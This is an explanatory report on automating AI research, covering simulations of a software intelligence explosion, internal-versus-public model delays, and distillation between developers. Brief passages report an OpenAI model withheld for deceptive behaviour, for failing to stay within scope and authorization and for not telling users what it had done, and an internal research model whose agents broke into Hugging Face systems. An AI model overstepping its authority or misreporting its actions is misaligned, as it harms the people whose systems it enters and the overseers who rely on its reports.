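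A good version of the experiment would start every team with the same code and the same goal, such as reaching a given capability with less training compute. The developer would then randomly assign each team separate budgets for agents and experiments. If teams with many more agents got ahead only when they also had more chips for experiments, compute would be the limit. Some teams should instead split a single budget between agents and experiments, so that the results also show how many chips are worth giving to agents.

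The developer would also need to vary the size of the experiments to resolve the conflict between Whitfill and Wu's two answers. Given equal compute, some teams could run thousands of tiny experiments and others a handful near the frontier scale. The developer would then try each team's best method in a large training run. If the methods from tiny experiments held up, frontier-scale experiments would look much less essential, and the case for a hard limit would look much weaker. The large runs would be the most expensive part, but they are necessary because good results at small scale don't always transfer, as Anthropic found with its team of agents.

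## Estimating how fast and how far an acceleration would run

A company that fully automated its research might speed up tenfold and stall within weeks, or speed up only a little at first and keep accelerating for years. The outcome depends on how much the pace jumps when AI takes over the research, whether the pace then rises or falls, and how much software can still improve before it reaches a ceiling. The return to research, estimated earlier, mainly affects whether the pace rises or falls after the initial jump.

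### The Davidson and Houlden simulation

Davidson and Houlden estimate all three in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* Their simulation starts when a company deploys AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour. From then on, the number of chips stays fixed, nobody pauses the work for safety or legal checks, and only software improves.

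They count software in copies of the AI researcher, so any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies is one doubling. After each doubling, the time needed for the next one changes by a factor of:

2^[*p* × (1/*r* − 1)]

Here *r* is the return to research labour when chips are fixed, and *p* is how strongly the pace responds to more researchers working in parallel. The simulation repeatedly draws these values at random from the ranges below.

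| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Response to parallel labour, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the middle case, software that used to double every three months now doubles in 11 days. Progress accelerates only gently after that initial jump, with the next doubling taking about 3 per cent less time. The simulation steadily lowers *r* as software approaches its ceiling, so *r* falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, and progress slows from there.

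In 57 per cent of all the draws, at least three years of ordinary AI progress happen within one year, and in 18 per cent at least ten years do. Ordinary progress comes from both chips and software. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to each, so matching three ordinary years through software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT.

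The table compares their results with a calculation in which the pace stays constant after the initial jump until software reaches the ceiling.

| Progress | Simulation | Constant pace after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 10% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

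The best-known result, three years of progress in one year, could come almost entirely from the initial speed-up. A sixfold or greater speed-up would be enough, and 60 per cent of the sampled values are that large. Feedback matters much more for the shorter and larger bursts of progress.

### What is measured and what is guessed

The size of the initial speed-up is mostly a matter of opinion. Five AI researchers guessed how much faster overall progress would be with this much extra labour, and their answers imply that software progress would be about ten times faster. When they considered each source of improvement separately, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. A simple formula that gives labour and compute equal weight produces a 15-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden chose an eightfold speed-up, partly because weaker AI will already have made some of the easy improvements.

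The formula assumes that labour can always partly replace compute. With a ρ of −0.4, the value researchers at Epoch AI used, 900 times the labour would make progress only 4.8 times as fast. That is close to the limit of 5.7 times, so further feedback could add little unless experiments also needed less compute.

The return to research starts from a measurement, which Davidson and Houlden then adjust five times.

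| Adjustment | Return afterwards |
|---|---|
| None: efficiency gains in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after pretraining too | 4 |
| Experimental compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation | 1.2 |

The fifth row uses two measured rates of progress in image recognition, but most of the other adjustments are judgement calls. The doubling in the second row, which draws on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, matters most. Without it, the estimate would end at 0.6, which means progress would slow from the start.

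That doubling treats a more capable model as equivalent to a larger number of copies. Tadepalli objects that this kind of modelling implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the first GPT. If no number of students could, greater capability could be worth far more than Davidson and Houlden assume, but more copies of a mediocre researcher would be worth much less.

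The distance to the ceiling is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first automated researchers takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning, with a range of 100 to a million times. They treat this gap as room for improvement. They then estimate how far human learning itself is from the best possible, given that people see little data for the size of their brains and spend most of their time on things other than AI research.

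In total, they expect training efficiency to improve by a factor of between a million (10^6) and 10^16 before it reaches the ceiling. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years, which is slightly less than three factors of ten, compared with six for the low estimate.

Davidson and Houlden say the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". They also tried a gradual version, in which AI's help grows over five years before research is fully automated. The chance of ten years' progress in one year then rises to 32 per cent, probably because this version starts with higher returns and more room below the ceiling.

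### Growth spurts

The simulation treats software as a single quantity, but AI may improve some parts of training much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues think this unevenness is likely to cause growth spurts that end when the slower-improving parts limit further progress.

Suppose, with invented figures, that training has two necessary parts and AI can improve only one of them. That part initially uses 90 per cent of the compute. Each doubling of its efficiency takes 25 per cent less time than the last, so progress on that part alone accelerates.

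| Doubling of the part AI improves | Months taken | Overall efficiency afterwards | Overall growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 1.8x | 5.1% |
| Second | 9 | 3.1x | 6.0% |
| Third | 6.8 | 4.7x | 6.5% |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 6.4x | 6.3% |
| Fifth | 3.8 | 7.8x | 5.4% |
| Sixth | 2.8 | 8.8x | 4.2% |

After the third doubling, an observer would have seen overall progress accelerate for more than two years and might reasonably expect the acceleration to continue. By the sixth doubling, overall progress is slower than it was at the start. The other part still needs its original 10 per cent of the compute, so overall efficiency can never rise more than tenfold.

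A spurt can also end because the part AI improves can't get any better, as when kernels already run as fast as the hardware allows. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and smaller ones in designing new architectures. If AI then learned to improve the part that was holding progress back, a new spurt could begin.

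### Training time as a brake

A better training method can't make the company's AI researchers more capable until the company has used it to train a successor model. But better tools and faster inference help the current model immediately, so a long training run slows the feedback without stopping it.

Burtsev finds that once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly the feedback can build. His reproduction number measures growth per cycle, so how fast improvements grow in calendar time also depends on how long a cycle lasts. If the number is 1.2, improvements become 1.44 times as large after a year of six-month cycles and 8.9 times as large after a year of monthly cycles.

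Davidson and Houlden include this slowdown in another version of their simulation. Each time the pace of research doubles, training time has to halve, and the company uses one doubling of software to shorten the run. If the pace would otherwise double after five doublings of software, it now takes six.

The brake hardly affects the results. With it, the chance of three years' progress in one year is 57 per cent, compared with 56 per cent without it, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year is 19 per cent, compared with 17 per cent. A company whose research is slowing can allow longer training runs, which softens the slowdown and helps explain the slight rise.

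This version assumes that training can keep getting shorter. To keep up with research that was 32 times as fast, a 100-day run would have to finish in about three days. That may be impossible for reinforcement learning on long tasks. If a run needs 200 updates, and each update waits for attempts that take an hour, the run takes more than eight days however many chips the company has. The company could shorten the tasks or overlap the updates, but the model might be worse as a result.

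### Adding money and hardware

Holding the number of chips fixed leaves out one of the main causes of AI progress so far. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that make one another more productive, with higher economic output paying for more research. Growth is "explosive" in this model if the technological and economic feedback loops together overcome the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

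In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, growth reaches a singularity, the point where the equations give an infinite value, within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the result means growth would continue until it met a limit missing from the equations. It is not a forecast for 2032, because no company has fully automated its software research.

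The economic loop could matter well before then. Cunningham and colleagues show that its strength adds to that of the software loop, which they put at about 0.59. They cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue roughly triples each year. If better models cause all of that growth, and the index of capabilities rises 15 points a year, each point brings in about 7 per cent more revenue. If spending on training chips rose in proportion to revenue, it would add about 0.48, bringing the total to about 1.07, just past the threshold of 1.

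That total is probably too high. It falls to about 0.67 if labour has a weight of one third in research. Some of the revenue also comes from better marketing or wider adoption, not better models. But the total shows how a company could sustain an acceleration with money and software together when software alone would not be enough.

Such growth soon needs enormous sums. If a company earning $50 billion a year tripled its earnings every year, it would earn more than $36 trillion a year after six years, which is more than the US economy produces today. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the possible limits, along with local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

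Charles Jones, whose 1995 model underlies much of this work, expects a slower effect on the economy. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) argues that growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that slow down everything else. For example, computers can invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

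Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long it will take to automate the last tasks, and progress on the easy ones is weak evidence of that.

### Forecasts of different events

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (April 2025), AI takes over AI research during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The writers wanted to make specific claims, even though each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true. Davidson and Houlden give roughly a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would be faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*.

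In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly again.

An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company that reached this milestone might still employ those engineers, and its researchers might still choose every experiment. Reaching it would be strong evidence that AI does useful software engineering work, but it would not show that progress had become self-sustaining.

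In August 2025, METR published a survey of forecasts for effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, gave 8 per cent. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that an acceleration from software alone would last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

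| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | A company would give up its software engineers before its coding AI | Median of mid-2028 in the Q1 update | None |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | An AI system could build its own successor autonomously | 60% by the end of 2028 | None |
| Experts and superforecasters, August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 20% and 8% by 2029 | None |
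| Davidson and Houlden | At least three years of progress in one year | 57% | Full automation, fixed chips and no pauses |
| Davidson and colleagues | Growth reaches a singularity | Within six years | Full automation of software research and 5% elsewhere |

Many of these forecasts are compatible. Someone could expect an Automated Coder in 2028 and still think it unlikely that effective compute will grow three times as fast by 2029, because better coding may not remove the limits on experiments and chips. The survey's respondents also answered before the gains of 2026.

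### The measured pace

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. The index's growth rate rose by about 90 per cent in 2024, but these figures show no clear acceleration since then.

The forecasts can be tested against the same index. Davidson and Houlden assume that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, a tenfold increase adds about 15 points to the index, so this growth implies about 15 points a year, which matches the measured pace. Three years of progress in a single year would therefore add about 45 points, and ten years of progress in a single year would add about 150, if the index still worked at such high scores.

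METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. This may not conflict with the steady trend, because the figure includes unreleased models and METR's comparison period reaches back into 2023, so some of the speedup may be the acceleration of 2024. With other companies' models included, the estimate was only 1.4 times.

An acceleration of that size would be easy to miss at first. At 1.4 times the usual pace, the best score would be three points above the old trend after six months, a gap that a single strong or delayed release could explain. At three times the pace, it would by then be 15 points above the trend, or a year ahead. An acceleration as large as the one Davidson and Houlden consider more likely than not should therefore be obvious within months to anyone who can test the company's newest models.

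## Measuring how far internal models run ahead of public ones

Most outsiders can test a model only after its developer releases it, and by then the developer's staff may have used it for months. The size of this head start depends on how long the company keeps its models internal and how fast it improves them in the meantime.

### Four dates for each model

A timeline needs the dates when staff first use a model, when the company first discloses it, when selected outsiders get restricted access, and when the general public can use it.

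Anthropic has published most of these dates for Claude Mythos Preview. Two charts in *When AI builds itself* mark "internal access" separately from the model's release but don't give dates, which are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Early signs of strong capabilities worried the company, so for the first time it held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use. Staff then got an early version on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, 42 days later, Anthropic published the system card and opened the model to partner organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only.

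Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview. The public first got a near equivalent on 9 June, when Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is the same model without those safeguards, and is open only to a few trusted partners. By 9 June, Anthropic staff had been using Mythos Preview or its successor for 105 days.

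The first date matters for judging the effect on research, because an outsider who assumed that Mythos Preview began helping Anthropic's researchers in April would date the start six weeks too late. In a March poll, before the company had published anything about the model's abilities, staff reported producing four times as much.

OpenAI had a version of GPT-6 Astra for at least 27 days before the rollout began. It first warned publicly on 7 August 2026 that the model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its safety rules, so it must have had a version to assess by then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. According to Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, the rollout began on 3 September with a limited number of organisations, and paying ChatGPT subscribers were to follow within days.

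| | First internal use | First official disclosure | Restricted access | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | 7 April | 7 April | None; Fable 5 followed on 9 June |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August | 7 August | 3 September | Within days, for paying users |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By late September | Late September | None | None |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By 1 September | 8 September | None | Still unreleased on 6 October |

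These dates can exaggerate the head start, because the version that staff use first may be unfinished. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model throughout training and mostly reports test results for the final one. The model its staff had in February was not quite the one its partners got in April.

Long release delays also predate automated research. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4 in 2023 (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*).

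### Models that stay inside

In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards. OpenAI explained that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

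After cancelling the release, OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the network as it stood after pretraining, for further training. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. It is unclear whether Astra uses the same base. If it does, customers got much of the withheld model's capability after a fairly short delay, although they never got the version that failed the tests.

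OpenAI's other unreleased model became known on 8 September, when the company's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented the model's solution to a famous problem about the motion of fluids. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes the company's chronology. After hearing rumours on 1 September that other people had solved two such problems, OpenAI set the model to work on all the open ones. Its agents reached their solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours turning the proof into code that a computer could check.

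Astra's rollout began in the middle of those 88 hours, so on the day OpenAI launched its new flagship, it was already using another model for its hardest mathematics. Astra's own timeline would not have shown this. Measuring the head start on a given day requires comparing the best model inside the company with the best one outside, and these may belong to different generations.

The same model produced the papers that OpenAI released on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. On 26 October, the company announced more results from an unreleased model, including a solution to part of another prize problem, on Yang-Mills theory in physics. Five outside physicists accepted that result on 10 November, but the 1,147-page proof remained private, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. If this was still the September model, it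 had been in use for at least eight weeks without a release. The model could also be related to GPT-6.2 Astra, which appeared a week after the physicists' verdict.

Some internal models are never meant to become products. Стандарт reports that one such research model played the main role in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such a model has no release date to count back from, and outsiders might never have heard of it without the attack.

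### From delay to capability

Multiplying the delay by the pace of progress gives a rough estimate of the hidden capability. The table uses the usual pace of about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then two and three times that pace.

| Delay | Hidden at 15 points a year | At 30 points | At 45 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks (Mythos Preview, from staff to partners) | 1.7 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
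| 15 weeks (from Mythos Preview's internal use to Fable 5's release) | 4.3 | 8.6 | 13 |
| 4 months | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 |

A four-month release delay would put internal models ahead of public ones by just under a third of the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 at the usual pace of progress, and by nearly all 16 points at triple that pace.

GPT-4's six-month delay is less remarkable when converted to index points in the same way. The index was rising about half as fast then, so the delay amounted to about 4 points, roughly the same as a 15-week delay would today.

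The calculation gives an average, but the actual lead jumps whenever a model is finished or released. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months, each 5 points better than the last, and releases each one after two months. Its internal lead is 5 points half the time and zero the other half, for an average of 2.5. The lead can also be larger than the trend implies. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains were above its previous trend, so between February and April its staff were probably more than 1.7 points ahead of the public.

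The estimate is too high if the company stops work during the delay. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems in the autumn and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. A seven-week delay would normally put the internal model about 2 points ahead of the public one, but that lead doesn't grow while work is stopped.

Public models may give the wrong pace for internal progress if the delay before release is growing. If every model comes out four months late, public scores rise as fast as internal ones, four months later. But suppose a company's internal pace has doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, and over 12 months its delay grows from two months to eight. Its public models then cover only six months of internal progress in that year, or 15 points, which looks like no acceleration.

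The original claim describes this kind of company, whose public products become a worse guide to its internal models every year. The few known delays don't fit this pattern so far, since Mythos Preview's 15 weeks are shorter than GPT-4's six months. But developers so rarely publish the date of first internal use that a growing delay would be easy to miss.

### Reasons to withhold a model

Field and colleagues asked AI researchers what companies would do with models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. They invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Eleven were current or former research scientists at frontier companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

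Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The other six thought it would depend on the company or on what governments did. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for the looser expectation that companies or governments would increasingly reserve such systems for themselves.)

The sample is small and far from random. Only one in seven of those invited took part, and some participants recommended others. Field and colleagues also used Claude to sort the answers into these categories. The reasons are more useful than the percentages:

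- **Competitive advantage** came up in 12 interviews. Selling a model that speeds up research also gives it to rivals.
- **Scarce chips** came up in 10. Chips that serve customers can't run research at the same time, and one participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries.
- **Security** came up in 6. Competitors can copy or distil a public model, and other people may misuse it.

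On the other side, money came up in 10 interviews as a reason not to keep models secret. A startup founder thought secrecy was less likely than people assume, because companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. Government intervention came up in seven interviews, and one scientist at a frontier company expected the FBI to raid any developer that kept such a model to itself. Others pointed to cultures that value openness, or to customers who know uses for a model that its developer would never think of. A public success presumably also helps a company recruit.

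The chip argument is weaker than the tenfold return suggests. The first agents a company runs may well save ten times their cost, but each additional agent is worth less, especially once chips for experiments run short. At some point a paying customer is worth more than another agent. A company can also sell a smaller model that needs fewer chips. One participant predicted that companies would keep their largest models private and distil them into cheaper ones for the public.

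OpenAI's releases in the autumn of 2026 looked a little like this. It released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's standard price, and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, while withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. These releases don't show that OpenAI distilled either model from GPT-6.1 Astra.

Developers gave safety as the reason for the delays of 2026. A delay can also serve to advance their own research ahead of competitors', but they would be unlikely to publicize that reason. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because attackers could have used its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The forum post *claude mythos preview system card* quotes a passage saying that Anthropic's staff used the model "quite broadly", often with more freedom to act and less human interaction than earlier models. Using the model internally while withholding it from the public is consistent with the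 safety concern, because the staff are not the attackers Anthropic was worried about, but it still gave the company's researchers a model that no competitor could buy. OpenAI's pause is easier to attribute to safety alone, since the company lost research time as well as sales.

Commercial pressure seems to have kept the delays short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A longer delay would have come at a bad time for the company, though this doesn't prove that investors hurried the release.

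OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite rating it "High" for AI self-improvement, one of the dangerous capabilities it tracks. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as calling it the "first externally released model" to reach that level. This leaves open whether an internal model reached it earlier, and if so by how long.

### Hidden models and hidden effects

A company can publish a lot about a model without letting outsiders verify how much it contributes to research. Anthropic published more than 200 pages about Mythos Preview, including its conclusion that human research had produced the gains it could identify. It checked this by interviewing the people involved. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal its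 methods. Outsiders knew that the model existed, what it scored and who had access, but they had to take Anthropic's word on the one point that concerns feedback, which is whether AI had helped produce the gains. Anthropic was claiming a small effect, but a claim of a large one would have been just as hard to check.

General release lets any customer measure how well Fable 5 writes code, but it doesn't show how many experiments Anthropic ran with it or how much later the next model would have arrived without it.

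Nobody outside OpenAI can use its mathematics model, but anyone can examine much of the model's work. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published manuscripts on 372 groups of results. The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof. About 42 per cent of the main results had a version that a computer could check.

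This work sets a minimum for what the model can do, and correct proofs are good evidence even when the company has chosen which ones to publish. But they are weak evidence of the model's ability at AI research, where testing an idea may require an expensive training run. Secrecy is a problem even in mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, mathematicians complain that withholding details makes needless errors more likely and risks an illusion of progress.

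A model's effect on research also appears late. Mythos Preview could have influenced the successors Anthropic was developing after 24 February, but any benefit would show up in their scores only after they finished training. The three unreleased models in METR's November analysis finished training late enough to have benefited from months of work with Mythos Preview, so they are among the most informative models for judging whether a model's help with research improves its successors.

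## Judging whether the gains reach competitors

A company can speed up its research without pulling away from its competitors if they soon copy its improvements or discover them independently. How easily competitors can copy an improvement depends mostly on what form it takes.

| Gain | How it can reach a competitor | What the competitor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| An idea that fits in a sentence | Publication, staff moves, or a product that shows it works | Experiments to get it working, then a training run |
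| Code and kernels | Published code, staff moves, theft | Similar chips and software |
| Training data and environments | Outputs of released models, shared suppliers, theft | Systems for its own reinforcement learning |
| A large fleet of research agents | Renting a released model | Enough chips, or the money to rent them |

### From ideas to fleets of agents

Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and competitors built their own language models on it. Developers are more secretive about their best methods now, but competitors can still get ideas from a released product. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first versions of o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Several other developers released similar models within months, some using several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Once one company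 has shown that an approach works, others have good reason to put much more effort into it.

Gains can reach competitors even when little is public. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

A competitor that understood an idea on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months. It would also need experiments to get the details right. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. They would presumably need far less for experiments if they could adopt other companies' finished methods.

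Staff also carry ideas with them when they change companies. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where several of them had worked on GPT-3. Researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but others move in the opposite direction, so these moves don't always help the companies that are behind. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, so the leading companies can often hire people who know their competitors' methods.

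People interviewed by Field and colleagues also mentioned insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Competitors can learn from a milestone which problem is worth their computing power, even though it doesn't reveal the method.

A large body of code is hard to memorize, so taking it usually means copying files. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. The verdict doesn't establish that any developer used those secrets to train a better model. xAI's 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI is weaker evidence of theft. xAI alleged that OpenAI hired xAI staff to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied.

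Stolen code may also be less useful to a competitor than to the company that wrote it. AlphaEvolve's rule for Gemini's matrix multiplication, for example, suits Google's chips and the matrix shapes that Google's teams use. A competitor with other chips would have to redo much of the tuning.

Data and training environments can spread through companies that supply several developers. When Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, in June 2025, Google reportedly planned to take its business elsewhere. This shows that developers worry about leaks through suppliers, but it doesn't show that a leak occurred.

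The largest leak of this kind may be through a developer's own products. Epoch AI also thinks it possible that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. If so, much of a developer's advantage consists of good training examples, and anyone who pays can get such examples from its public models.

A fleet of agents can't leak in the same way. Competitors can rent released models, and Google Cloud sells AlphaEvolve, but they need chips or money to run these systems at scale. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If research comes to depend mainly on how many agents and experiments a company can run, that capacity will be both the most valuable gain and the hardest to copy.

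Automation could also make the other gains harder to copy. A departing researcher can quickly explain one important idea, but nobody could quickly explain thousands of small changes that agents have made to the training code, data and graders, most of which no single employee has read.

### Anthropic's distillation accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of running "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract Claude's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the three developers held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says they went through resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts.

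| | Exchanges | What the developer was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and rewording of politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, tool use, coding, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use |

These are unproven accusations by a competitor. Anthropic says it identified the developers with "high confidence" from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies, but its post doesn't include the records. Fortune (2026) reports the claims as allegations, and TechInformed noted at the time that none of the three developers had responded.

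Anthropic also has a stake in the conclusion because it supports limits on chip exports to China and uses the campaigns to argue that Chinese progress doesn't prove those limits have failed. By July, US AI companies wanted Washington to regulate distillation by Chinese developers, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026).

It is normal for a company to distill its own model, usually to make a smaller and cheaper version. Competitors can use another company's model in three ways. They can train their own model to imitate its answers, have the other company's model score their model's attempts, or have it write tasks for reinforcement learning. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader and asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would provide step-by-step examples to imitate.

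Treating the three alleged campaigns as one is misleading because they differ so much in size. MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1 per cent. Even if DeepSeek had used all 150,000 of its exchanges for grading, they would have covered only six training steps of the size Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2.6. DeepSeek could have got more out of them by training its own grader on Claude's verdicts, but 150,000 exchanges is still a small amount of data for a frontier model.

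Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 using about 4 billion tokens, so 100 billion could plausibly improve a model substantially.

### How much distillation transfers

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The table, based on figures Epoch AI collected, shows how much of R1's ability these models retained. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token. MATH is a set of competition math problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

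| | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The medium model is less than a fifth of the teacher's size. It nearly matches the teacher in mathematics but scores almost a third lower in science. A competitor that looked only at the mathematics results would greatly overestimate how much of the teacher's ability it had copied.

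Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. Distillation can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, so a competitor would still have to build environments and pay for the training.

Competitors should find it easier to copy Claude's coding ability than its research judgement. They can use tests to filter Claude's solutions to programming tasks, but if they collected millions of its decisions about which experiment to run, they wouldn't know which to keep.

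### Why withholding a model closes this channel

Distillation requires a model's outputs, so competitors can't start distilling a model until they can use it. Any delay before release therefore adds directly to the time they need to catch up by this method.

Anthropic alleges that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A competitor that fast would still have had to wait for Fable 5, which came out 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff started using the comparable Claude Mythos Preview. If the competitor had then collected its data instantly and trained for three months, it would have finished about six and a half months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview.

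Developers can also limit how much competitors learn from a model's outputs. Anthropic is working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers. It claims that Moonshot AI tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, which suggests that the final answers alone were not enough.

Selling a smaller model distilled from the private one gives competitors some access to the private model's gains, because they can distil the smaller model. The losses in the table above would then occur twice, once in each distillation.

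Withholding a model does not stop ideas from spreading, because staff can still leave and announcements can show competitors what is possible. When OpenAI presented its unreleased mathematics model's work on fluid motion in September 2026, competitors learned that a language model could do mathematics of that difficulty. The same kind of information had led other developers to pursue reasoning models in 2024, but the presentation did not give competitors the outputs they would need for large-scale distillation.

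### How far behind are the followers?

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a convenient measure of how far abilities have spread. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. An earlier analysis, covering 2023 to October 2025, found a three-month lag.

Epoch AI got the four-month figure by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the most recent date when the leading model of the time was not significantly better on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This test is generous because an open-weight model counts as having caught up even if it scores higher in only 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. If its score has to be higher outright, the lag is six months.

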